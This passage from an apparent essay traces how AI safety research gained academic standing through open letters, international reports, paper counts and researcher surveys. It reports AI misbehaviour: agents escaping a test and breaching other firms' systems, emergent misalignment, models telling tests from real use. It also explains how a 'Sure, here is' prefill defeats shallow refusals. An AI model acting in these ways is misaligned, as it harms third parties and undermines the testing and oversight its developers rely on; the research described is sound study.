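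Ng had earlier compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, but in October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to win licensing rules that would burden open-source competitors. LeCun made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton replied that he had left Google in order to speak freely about the threat, which is a good answer for himself but not for the executives who had signed beside him. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was giving away its models and stood to lose from licensing, but neither side's motives settle whether AI is dangerous.

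This split gives politicians little guidance. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bengio, Hinton and Russell publicly supported it. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image dataset had helped start the deep learning boom, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked Li and others to advise him. In 2025 he signed a narrower law based mostly on transparency. Industry lobbying probably mattered at least as much as the scientists did, but because the scientists disagreed, Newsom could have cited eminent researchers in support of either decision.

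By 2023, Turing Award winners disagreed about the danger that the AAAI panel had played down. Senior endorsement had made the subject respectable to discuss, though it had not shown who was right. When Hinton and Ng talked in June 2023, they agreed that AI scientists needed to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had on warming, if they were to shape good policy.

### From signatures to summaries of research

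*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), posted in October 2023 and published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, made a fuller case. The group of 25 also included a third Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao, as well as Russell, Krueger and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper described two ways people could lose control of AI. A system with a wrong objective, the danger Russell had described, might gain money, allies or copies of itself to pursue that objective. Or people might hand over control voluntarily, because any company or army that kept paying humans to check AI decisions would fall behind its rivals.

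Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to be responsible for proving their systems safe, and to make "if-then" commitments to take specific precautions if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. They conceded that researchers did not agree on exactly how extreme risks arise.

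This paper relies on published research as well as its authors' reputations. It cites 22 works on unintended goals, power-seeking, oversight, robustness, interpretability and deception, and its reference list gives a peer-reviewed venue for 12 of them, including *The Off-Switch Game*. The true number is higher, because some of the works it lists as preprints have also passed peer review. It cites the extinction statement only to show that researchers had issued warnings.

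After the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed an international report summarising the science, with Bengio as chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the draft. The countries named on the panel include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies also sent comments, but the writers had the final say. The report makes no policy recommendations.

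The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the broader subjects largely to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This change moved the series closer to the narrow meaning of AI safety and further from the concerns of AI ethics.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a more cautious claim about loss of control than the 2023 signatories did. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk but are improving in relevant areas. It also finds that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This counts against LeCun's comparison of AI to jet engines, which were made safe by gradual refinement, because that process depends on faults showing up in testing.

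The report's authority depends partly on disagreement among its contributors. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was a senior adviser alongside Hinton and Russell, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and had rejected the focus on superintelligence. Both could contribute because the report does not claim to represent the views of any individual contributor. Contributing to it is therefore weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than signing the extinction statement, but the text has withstood criticism from people who would never have signed that statement.

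Peer review covers only part of the report's evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven, strong for harms such as AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but dependent on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for risks from future systems. Two of their main findings about misuse, on biological weapons and cyberattacks, draw on companies' own tests and security analyses, which no journal has refereed. A reasonable guess is that a little over half of the technical evidence on loss of control is peer reviewed, as in the *Science* paper, because both documents draw on the same small literature. The share is probably lower for misuse. The expert reviewers checked how the writers used their sources, which does not replace peer review of the sources themselves.

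*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) built on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025, while many machine learning researchers were in Singapore for ICLR, and listed research problems they broadly agreed on. They drew on earlier agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and others. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included people from the Shanghai AI Lab, the EU's AI Office, and the Indian, Japanese, Korean and British governments or their safety institutes. This is modest evidence of academic standing, because agreeing that a problem deserves study is much easier than agreeing on the odds of extinction. It is still solid evidence, because institutions in rival countries accepted the same list of topics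 as research.

### Employees ask for a brake

In 2025, another mass-signed statement, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The institute now lists 134,015 signatures. The next major statement had far fewer signatories, but they worked at the companies building AI systems.

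On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They believed their companies were close to automating AI research, and feared that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder stressed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that this was not a request for a pause, but 6abc ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

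*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter (267) signed anonymously, which suggests that some still saw a risk in being named. By early August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, all signed. In 2016 they were researchers proposing experiments, but by the time they signed, Amodei ran Anthropic, Olah was one of its co-founders and Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, so their names carried authority in themselves.

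The signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman hoped the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The text offers no studies and relies on what its signatories see at work, which outsiders cannot check and few could contradict.

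### The intelligence explosion, seventeen years after Asilomar

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) returned to the idea that the AAAI panel had received with scepticism. Eric Horvitz, who had convened and co-chaired that panel, was one of the paper's 22 authors. Others included Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andrew Barto, who had won a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. According to a Greek news report, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

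Some members of the 2009 panel had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether it can happen through better software alone depends largely on the returns to research effort, called r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, assuming that AI does all the research and that more efficient software lets proportionally more AI researchers run on the same chips.

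If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort makes the automated workforce about 2.8 times as large. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 70% of the time the first one took, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only about 1.7 times, each doubling takes roughly 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, with no other obstacles, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about 18 months.

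They acknowledge that the estimates of r come from limited data. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the few available figures suggest that a shortage of computing power would prevent the explosion. They found no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs that can take three months or more, would delay progress.

Much of the evidence that AI is already automating research comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and another author, the economist Anton Korinek, works there. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report such figures in a standard form and allow outside audits, which would make their own evidence easier to check.

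The 22-author paper cites the *Science* paper and the 2026 international report for the claim that loss of control could end in human extinction. Bengio led both cited documents, and seven of the 22 authors also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Readers who count these documents separately will overestimate how many independent judgements they represent. The 22-author paper had apparently not passed peer review by November 2026, when *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cited it as a working paper.

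### Whom the documents moved

Politicians soon quoted the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did so in October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Seven months earlier, his government had promised to avoid heavy-handed laws. The statement gave both leaders a sentence they could repeat on the authority of hundreds of experts, which no technical paper had done. But ministers had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and met the heads of AI companies, so the quotations are better evidence of how leaders justified their attention than of what caused it.

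The timing offers weaker evidence that the endorsements influenced funders. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement and so soon after the pause letter that the plans were probably already under way. The money did bring safety researchers into government, including Krueger, who served as a research director of the taskforce that year.

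Press coverage of most of these documents focused on their best-known names. Olson's (2026) Axios report on the September paper, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, put "AI pioneers" in its headline. A Romanian report from HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, led with the "godfathers of AI" and noted that LeCun, the third of them, had not taken part. The September paper marks Alan Chan and Sören Mindermann with asterisks as its lead authors, but they are less well known.

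The companies responded more to events than to letters. In 2023, an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures did not produce a pause in training. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, trying to score higher on a security evaluation, had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents resembled Russell's coffee-fetching robot more than a machine with a will to dominate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

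State lawmakers drew on both the incident and the letter. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to cooperate "to pace the frontier of AI development". The phrase echoed the employees' statement, but the lawmakers said the recent behaviour of AI models had alarmed them.

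## The growth of the peer-reviewed literature, 2018–2026

While well-known scientists were signing statements about AI safety, thousands of less famous researchers were writing papers on it. Counts of those papers range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, mostly because the people counting define safety differently.

### Four counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published the largest count of AI safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 came out between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, roughly quadrupling, with an especially large increase in 2023. Safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

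ETO wanted to capture everything that people commonly link to AI safety or security, and did not limit its count to existential risks, as Semafor reported in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Its staff wrote rules that sorted articles by keywords, publication year and similar clues, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a training set for a classifier, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*. The classifier sometimes picks out irrelevant articles, so ETO treats its figures as estimates. Newer tables in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. They give no worldwide total, but they attribute 11,829 articles, or 21%, to American organisations, which implies roughly 56,000 in all.

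Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses keyword searches to count "responsible AI" papers at six conferences: AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and two that specialise in AI ethics. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 329 such papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025. HAI tracks four topics: privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Security and safety was the largest in 2025, with 641 papers, up from 276 in 2023 and 521 in 2024. Responsible AI still accounts for only about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences, a share HAI describes as flat since 2019.

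For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read papers closely to learn what safety researchers work on, and did not try to count them all. On 1 November 2023 they searched two scholarly databases for AI papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by starting from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They excluded papers that gave no safety motivation or applied to only one narrow use of AI, which left 383, most of them peer reviewed.

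Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest, on "undesirable behavior", covered systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition, like aviation safety, and that defining it by extinction shuts out many people who do the work. Kasirzadeh added, in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, that a narrow focus can make practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

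Their review is good evidence that the literature is broad, but their search terms partly determined the result, because a search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the writing about loss of control appears, a limit they acknowledge.

The narrowest of the four counts comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 by title and abstract. Work on truthfulness, explainability, fairness and ethics went into separate classes, and the "AI safety" class, limited to work on frontier systems and misalignment, held 2,328 papers. Its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro, who used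 a similar definition at ten conferences, found 6.4% in 2025.

| Source | What counts as safety | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Stanford HAI | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Six conferences, 2025 | 1,521 | About 8% at the general conferences |
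| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety, robustness or alignment as a stated motivation | Mainly peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023 | 383 | Not given |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier systems and misalignment | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

### The same papers under three definitions

These totals cover different years and venues, so a fair comparison needs a single set of papers. This section uses the 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

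- **Broad.** Stanford HAI's share for these conferences in 2025 was between 7.6% and 8%. If it really has been flat, about 4,300 of the papers concern responsible AI.
- **Narrow.** The language model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.
- **Loss of control.** The post also divides the safety class into 17 topics. Four of them deal directly with AI that might work against people: scheming and deception (34 papers), agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents (27), control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators (9), and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (5). Together they make 75 papers, or about one in 740.

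The broad total is therefore more than 50 times the smallest. A broader definition of loss of control would add scalable oversight (164 papers), tests for dangerous capabilities (55) and monitoring (53), bringing its total to 347, still only 0.6% of the papers.

I. J. Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would recognise the 75 papers as work on their problem, and probably most of the 347. *Concrete Problems*, written by younger researchers, would support a much broader count because its list includes robustness. Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, is best known for interpretability, the largest topic in the safety class with 657 papers. Some interpretability researchers hope to catch a model that is deceiving people, while others just want to know how neural networks work, and an abstract often doesn't show which aim a paper has.

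Whether safety has grown relative to the rest of AI also depends on the definition. By Stanford HAI's measure, responsible AI has only kept pace with the field, whereas the narrow share has increased about 25-fold. Both could be roughly right if work on frontier models has displaced other subjects within the broad category. The rise in security and safety from 25% of HAI's topic labels in 2023 to 37% in 2025 is consistent with this. But HAI's keyword search must also miss many papers. In 2026 the narrow class alone made up a larger share of papers than HAI had found for all of responsible AI a year earlier, which suggests that many papers on alignment training and interpretability don't use HAI's keywords.

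### Prizes and a paper in *Nature*

In April 2025 ICLR gave one of its three Outstanding Paper awards to a paper on safety (ICLR, 2025). A committee of nine began with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had given exceptionally high scores, and ranked the finalists on qualities such as theoretical insight and experimental rigour. If about 6.4% of papers that year concerned safety, a committee drawing three winners at random would have had an 18% chance of picking at least one safety paper. The award therefore doesn't show that committees favour safety research, though it is hard to reconcile with the old view that the subject was unserious.

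The winning paper, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), explained why a chatbot's refusals are so easy to get around. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. A model might learn to begin its reply to a dangerous request with "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If an attacker can make it begin with "Sure, here is", it tends to carry on much as it would have without safety training. Further training can also wear away the safe opening, even when the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues made models more resistant to some common attacks by extending safety training beyond the opening tokens. They also protected the safe behaviour by limiting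 how much later training could change the opening tokens.

That July, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) won a Best Paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Ji and colleagues found that further training tends to push an aligned model back towards its behaviour before alignment, a property they called elasticity. They derived from data compression theory that further training undermines alignment far more than it undermines what the model learned from its original training text, potentially by orders of magnitude. In their experiments, the effect grew with model size and the amount of original training data. If that pattern continues, alignment will be harder to preserve in larger models.

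The most prominent publication, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws, and the retrained model did so more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, it generated the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment, also appeared in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

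In the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* also released, one referee notes that the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had deliberately asked for insecure code. The flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the change, and what it implied about the writer's intentions may matter. Nature Asia (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another. Betley and colleagues concluded that alignment needs to become a mature science that can predict such effects, which is close to what the founders of AI safety had been asking for.

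All three papers report faults in alignment training that researchers can reproduce on existing models, so referees could see that the results mattered without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

### A track and a journal

AAAI, whose panel had played down the danger in 2009, included a special track on AI alignment in its 2025 conference. Papers in such a track are more likely to get reviewers who know the subject, but their acceptances are harder to compare with those in the main programme.

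Alignment may soon have a journal as well. In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced plans for a peer-reviewed venue that would start with theoretical and conceptual work. They argued that machine learning conferences are a poor fit for such work because it doesn't improve scores on standard benchmarks. Their advisers include Victoria Krakovna, Marcus Hutter and the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson. They expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers within about a month of receiving them.

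Under the policies in *An Alignment Journal*, the editors would pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and ask one of them to write a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers admit that payment may look odd or untrustworthy to other academics. When a reader asked about publishing speculative philosophy, a category that would include much of the founders' writing, one organiser replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new journal.

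The journal is better evidence of the field's ambitions than of its acceptance elsewhere, because people inside the field are creating it with philanthropic money to make up for what other venues lack. It could also reduce the field's contact with other researchers if alignment papers stop going to general conferences, though the organisers plan to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines to prevent this.

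### Research that skips review

Much of the best-known safety research comes from companies that can publish on their own websites without peer review. They also submit some of it to conferences. In the narrow conference count, researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. It is hard to measure how much they release in other forms. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* describes one attempt, which used a language model to classify company publications by title, but company blog posts are not comparable with indexed papers.

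Companies check research before release, but not always for accuracy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that this influenced which projects people took on. Another former researcher said the bar for claims about AI's benefits was much lower than for claims about its dangers. These are two people's accounts of one company, and Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds much of the field. If these accounts are typical, company research published without peer review leaves out some unfavorable findings.

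Researchers outside the companies often prefer preprints and forums too. According to Transformer, David Krueger wrote in 2023 that non-academic safety researchers told him they didn't submit to machine learning venues because the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy with other things. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. Other critics compare research on scheming to the study of ape language fifty years ago, in which a small group of enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behaviour.

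Peer review also misses some problems. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined each language model's results on standard tests into a general capability score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Suppose four models, each more capable than the last by the same amount, score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety test. The fourth model's developers could report a ten-point gain in safety, but the trend across the first three would have predicted that gain from capability alone. A higher score on such a test is evidence of a safety improvement only if it exceeds what the trend predicts.

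This makes the counts less reliable, because a language model classifying papers by title and abstract will record a paper as safety research whether or not its benchmark measures anything distinct. The problem is smaller for interpretability, where few papers depend on such scores, than for work presented as making models more truthful or ethical. Hendrycks's own strategy of recruiting researchers through benchmarks encouraged the practice he was criticising.

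### Should safety researchers submit their work?

The main argument for peer review is that outside reviewers find errors and earlier work that a close circle has missed. Formal publication also counts towards academic jobs, while forum posts and workshop papers usually don't. The planned journal's organisers add that people who explain AI risk to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed research. Transformer notes that most American adults are confident that scientists act in the public interest, and that a field that skips the usual checks gives up some of the credibility it inherits from science.

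The main argument against peer review is delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said some people expect human-level AI within two years and see writing papers as a waste of time. The quality of reviews is also uneven. ICML has condemned reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews, and a good forum discussion can be quicker and more detailed than an official review.

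Delay is a weak reason not to submit a paper, because authors can post a preprint instead of waiting for a decision. Betley and colleagues had described emergent misalignment in earlier work, so other researchers could study it before *Nature* accepted a paper on it. Submission still takes time for writing and answering reviewers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the readers an author wants. A preprint is enough to warn engineers about a fault in current models, but a sceptical professor or a legislator has more reason to want independent checking first.

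Another objection is that peer review may change what the field studies. Authors who need acceptances have a reason to choose experiments on current systems over theories about future ones. There may be only 75 papers on loss of control partly because reviewers lacked the background to judge such work, but also because many authors never submitted it or because it wasn't good enough. Counts of published papers can't show how much each explanation matters, since they leave out rejected papers.

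### Growth set against events

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had grown at an increasing rate since 2016, the year Russell's Berkeley centre opened and *Concrete Problems* appeared, and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning. The narrow count shows little sign of a boom for years afterwards. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted only nine safety papers in 2019, six years after Russell's panel in Beijing, and five of the nine had links to a known safety organisation or funder. Early endorsements and the money that followed may well have helped create this small core, but they had not yet drawn in machine learning researchers at large.

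Growth sped up sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Stanford HAI's total rose by 8% in 2022 and 43% in 2023. The extinction statement can't have caused the 2023 rise, because it came out on 30 May, after that year's NeurIPS submission deadline. The pause letter came out less than two months before the deadline, which was too little time for most projects. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause, although it also came too late to affect papers at the earliest 2023 conferences.

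The narrow share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024. Only the submission deadlines might separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the two statements, because yearly totals combine conferences with different deadlines. The ICLR deadline fell in September 2023, about ten months after ChatGPT but only four after the extinction statement, while the NeurIPS deadline was the following May. A sharp rise at ICLR would favour ChatGPT as the cause, whereas a rise that began only at NeurIPS would make the statements a more plausible cause.

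Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards account for 942 of the 2,328 papers in the narrow count, and most such work needs a capable language model to experiment on. Because the narrow count covers frontier systems, its share would have risen somewhat as language models came to dominate machine learning, even if researchers had become no more worried.

Authorship is the best evidence that endorsements alone did not drive the boom. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Papers without such a link therefore account for about 85% of the growth since 2019, or slightly less allowing for the roughly 10% of affiliations that the search probably missed. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the narrow papers, about 5%, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and 2023 letters,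 appears in eight. Bengio's institute, Mila, led 46, the second-highest total of any organisation, but the method credited it leniently and the total doesn't separate papers from before and after he changed his mind.

The literature also grew quickly far from Berkeley and Montréal. By ETO's broad definition, safety articles with Chinese authors increased by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and those with Indian authors by 1,481% from a much lower base, compared with 66% for American authors. Much of this growth reflects the general expansion of AI research in both countries. Stanford HAI found that Chinese authors had overtaken Americans in responsible AI by 2025, with 812 papers to 394, but a year earlier it had reported 322 Chinese papers and 788 American ones. American output is unlikely to have halved in a year, so a change in how HAI assigned papers to countries may explain part of the reversal.

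## What machine learning researchers said in surveys and interviews

Most machine learning researchers never write a safety paper, but they review such papers, sit on hiring committees and advise students, so AI safety's academic standing depends partly on what they think of it. The best evidence of their views is a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016 with mostly the same questions.

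### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts recruits survey respondents by emailing people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 and 2024 they also included ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 results, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) the 2022 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) the 2023 results. AI Impacts did not release the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes the 2024 sample.

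| Round | People invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2015 authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at the same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six | 2,052, of which 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% |

The 2016 round is a convenient baseline for *Concrete Problems* and Russell's Berkeley centre, because researchers answered it in the weeks around the paper's release and before the centre opened. It is a poor baseline for earlier endorsements, since Russell had been speaking publicly for almost three years by then and the 2015 open letter had gathered its famous signatures. The 2016 figures already include any effect these had on opinion.

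Two of the questions bear most directly on AI safety's academic standing. AI Impacts showed respondents a passage by Russell on wrong objectives and asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem. It also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defined this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their abilities. Its examples included interpretability, formal verification and policy research as well as long-term existential risk, so a respondent could favour more safety research while thinking extinction from AI absurd.

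### Opinion moved before ChatGPT

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's argument points at a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| It points at one of the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Either of these two answers | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | 47% | 69% | 70% |

Published accounts differ slightly on the share of respondents in 2016 who wanted safety research prioritised more. The original paper's table of answers gives 47% (35% chose "more" and 12% "much more"), its text gives 48%, and AI Impacts later gave 49%. These differences are small compared with the rise of about 20 points after 2016.

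The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than seven months before Bengio signed the pause letter. By then the share of respondents wanting more safety research had risen by 22 points. It rose by one more point over the next fourteen months, which also included the release of GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

The share calling Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field, rose by 19 points from 2016 to 2022 and then fell by four in 2023. AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so these figures are less precise than they would be if everyone had answered. If 200 people answered this question in 2016 and another 200 in 2022, chance could produce a gap of about 10 points, well short of the 19-point rise. If 300 answered in 2022 and 1,300 in 2023, chance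 could produce a gap of about six points, which is enough to explain the four-point fall. The drop in the strongest answer, from 21% to 13%, is harder to attribute to chance.

The change of venues might have hidden a rise among the original group. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked. This makes a large hidden rise unlikely, though they don't say which questions those were.

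A separate survey suggests that the shift came even earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 wanted AI safety prioritised more. That is almost as high as the 2022 figure, and it predates GPT-3. However, the survey described safety more broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Few engineers would object to those goals, so the broader description probably explains some of the difference from 2016.

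### Shorter timelines without more concern

If AI progress had changed researchers' minds about safety, it would most likely have done so in the way Bengio described, by making powerful AI suddenly seem close and an old argument urgent. The surveys offer a way to check this, because AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. From the answers, it calculated the year by which respondents as a group gave this a 50% chance of happening.

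The average respondent's forecast for the arrival of human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, while support for safety research rose sharply. In 2023 the forecast came forward to 2047, but support hardly changed. The rise in support before 2022 therefore did not come from respondents expecting human-level AI sooner. Progress in AI may have contributed in some other way, for example by producing language models with abilities nobody had planned, which made odd behaviour in machines easier to imagine.

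The question about priorities asks for a comparison with the present, so concern may have grown somewhat even though the result stayed flat in a year of rapidly growing attention. Suppose a researcher in 2022 wanted twice as much safety research, and governments and companies had doubled it by late 2023. If she still wanted more, she would give the same answer as before, even though she now favoured a larger total.

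Estimates of the probability of disaster don't depend on the current level of research, and they show no general rise in 2023 either. Each respondent divided 100% among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average probability of the worst outcome was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The average answer to a more specific question, on human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023.

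About five months after the extinction statement, the average researcher's estimate of the danger was roughly the same as before. The statements may have kept it from falling, or persuaded some researchers while irritating others, but no net effect is visible.

Portfolio reports that the most quoted numbers from the 2024 round also concern disaster. The average answer on extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5%. The doubled median overstates the change, since the average rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group moves across the middle. The expected date of human-level AI moved five years earlier, to 2042. By December 2024 researchers had had more than a year and a half to absorb Bengio's and Hinton's warnings, and had also seen another year of better models. These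 figures can't separate the effects of the two.

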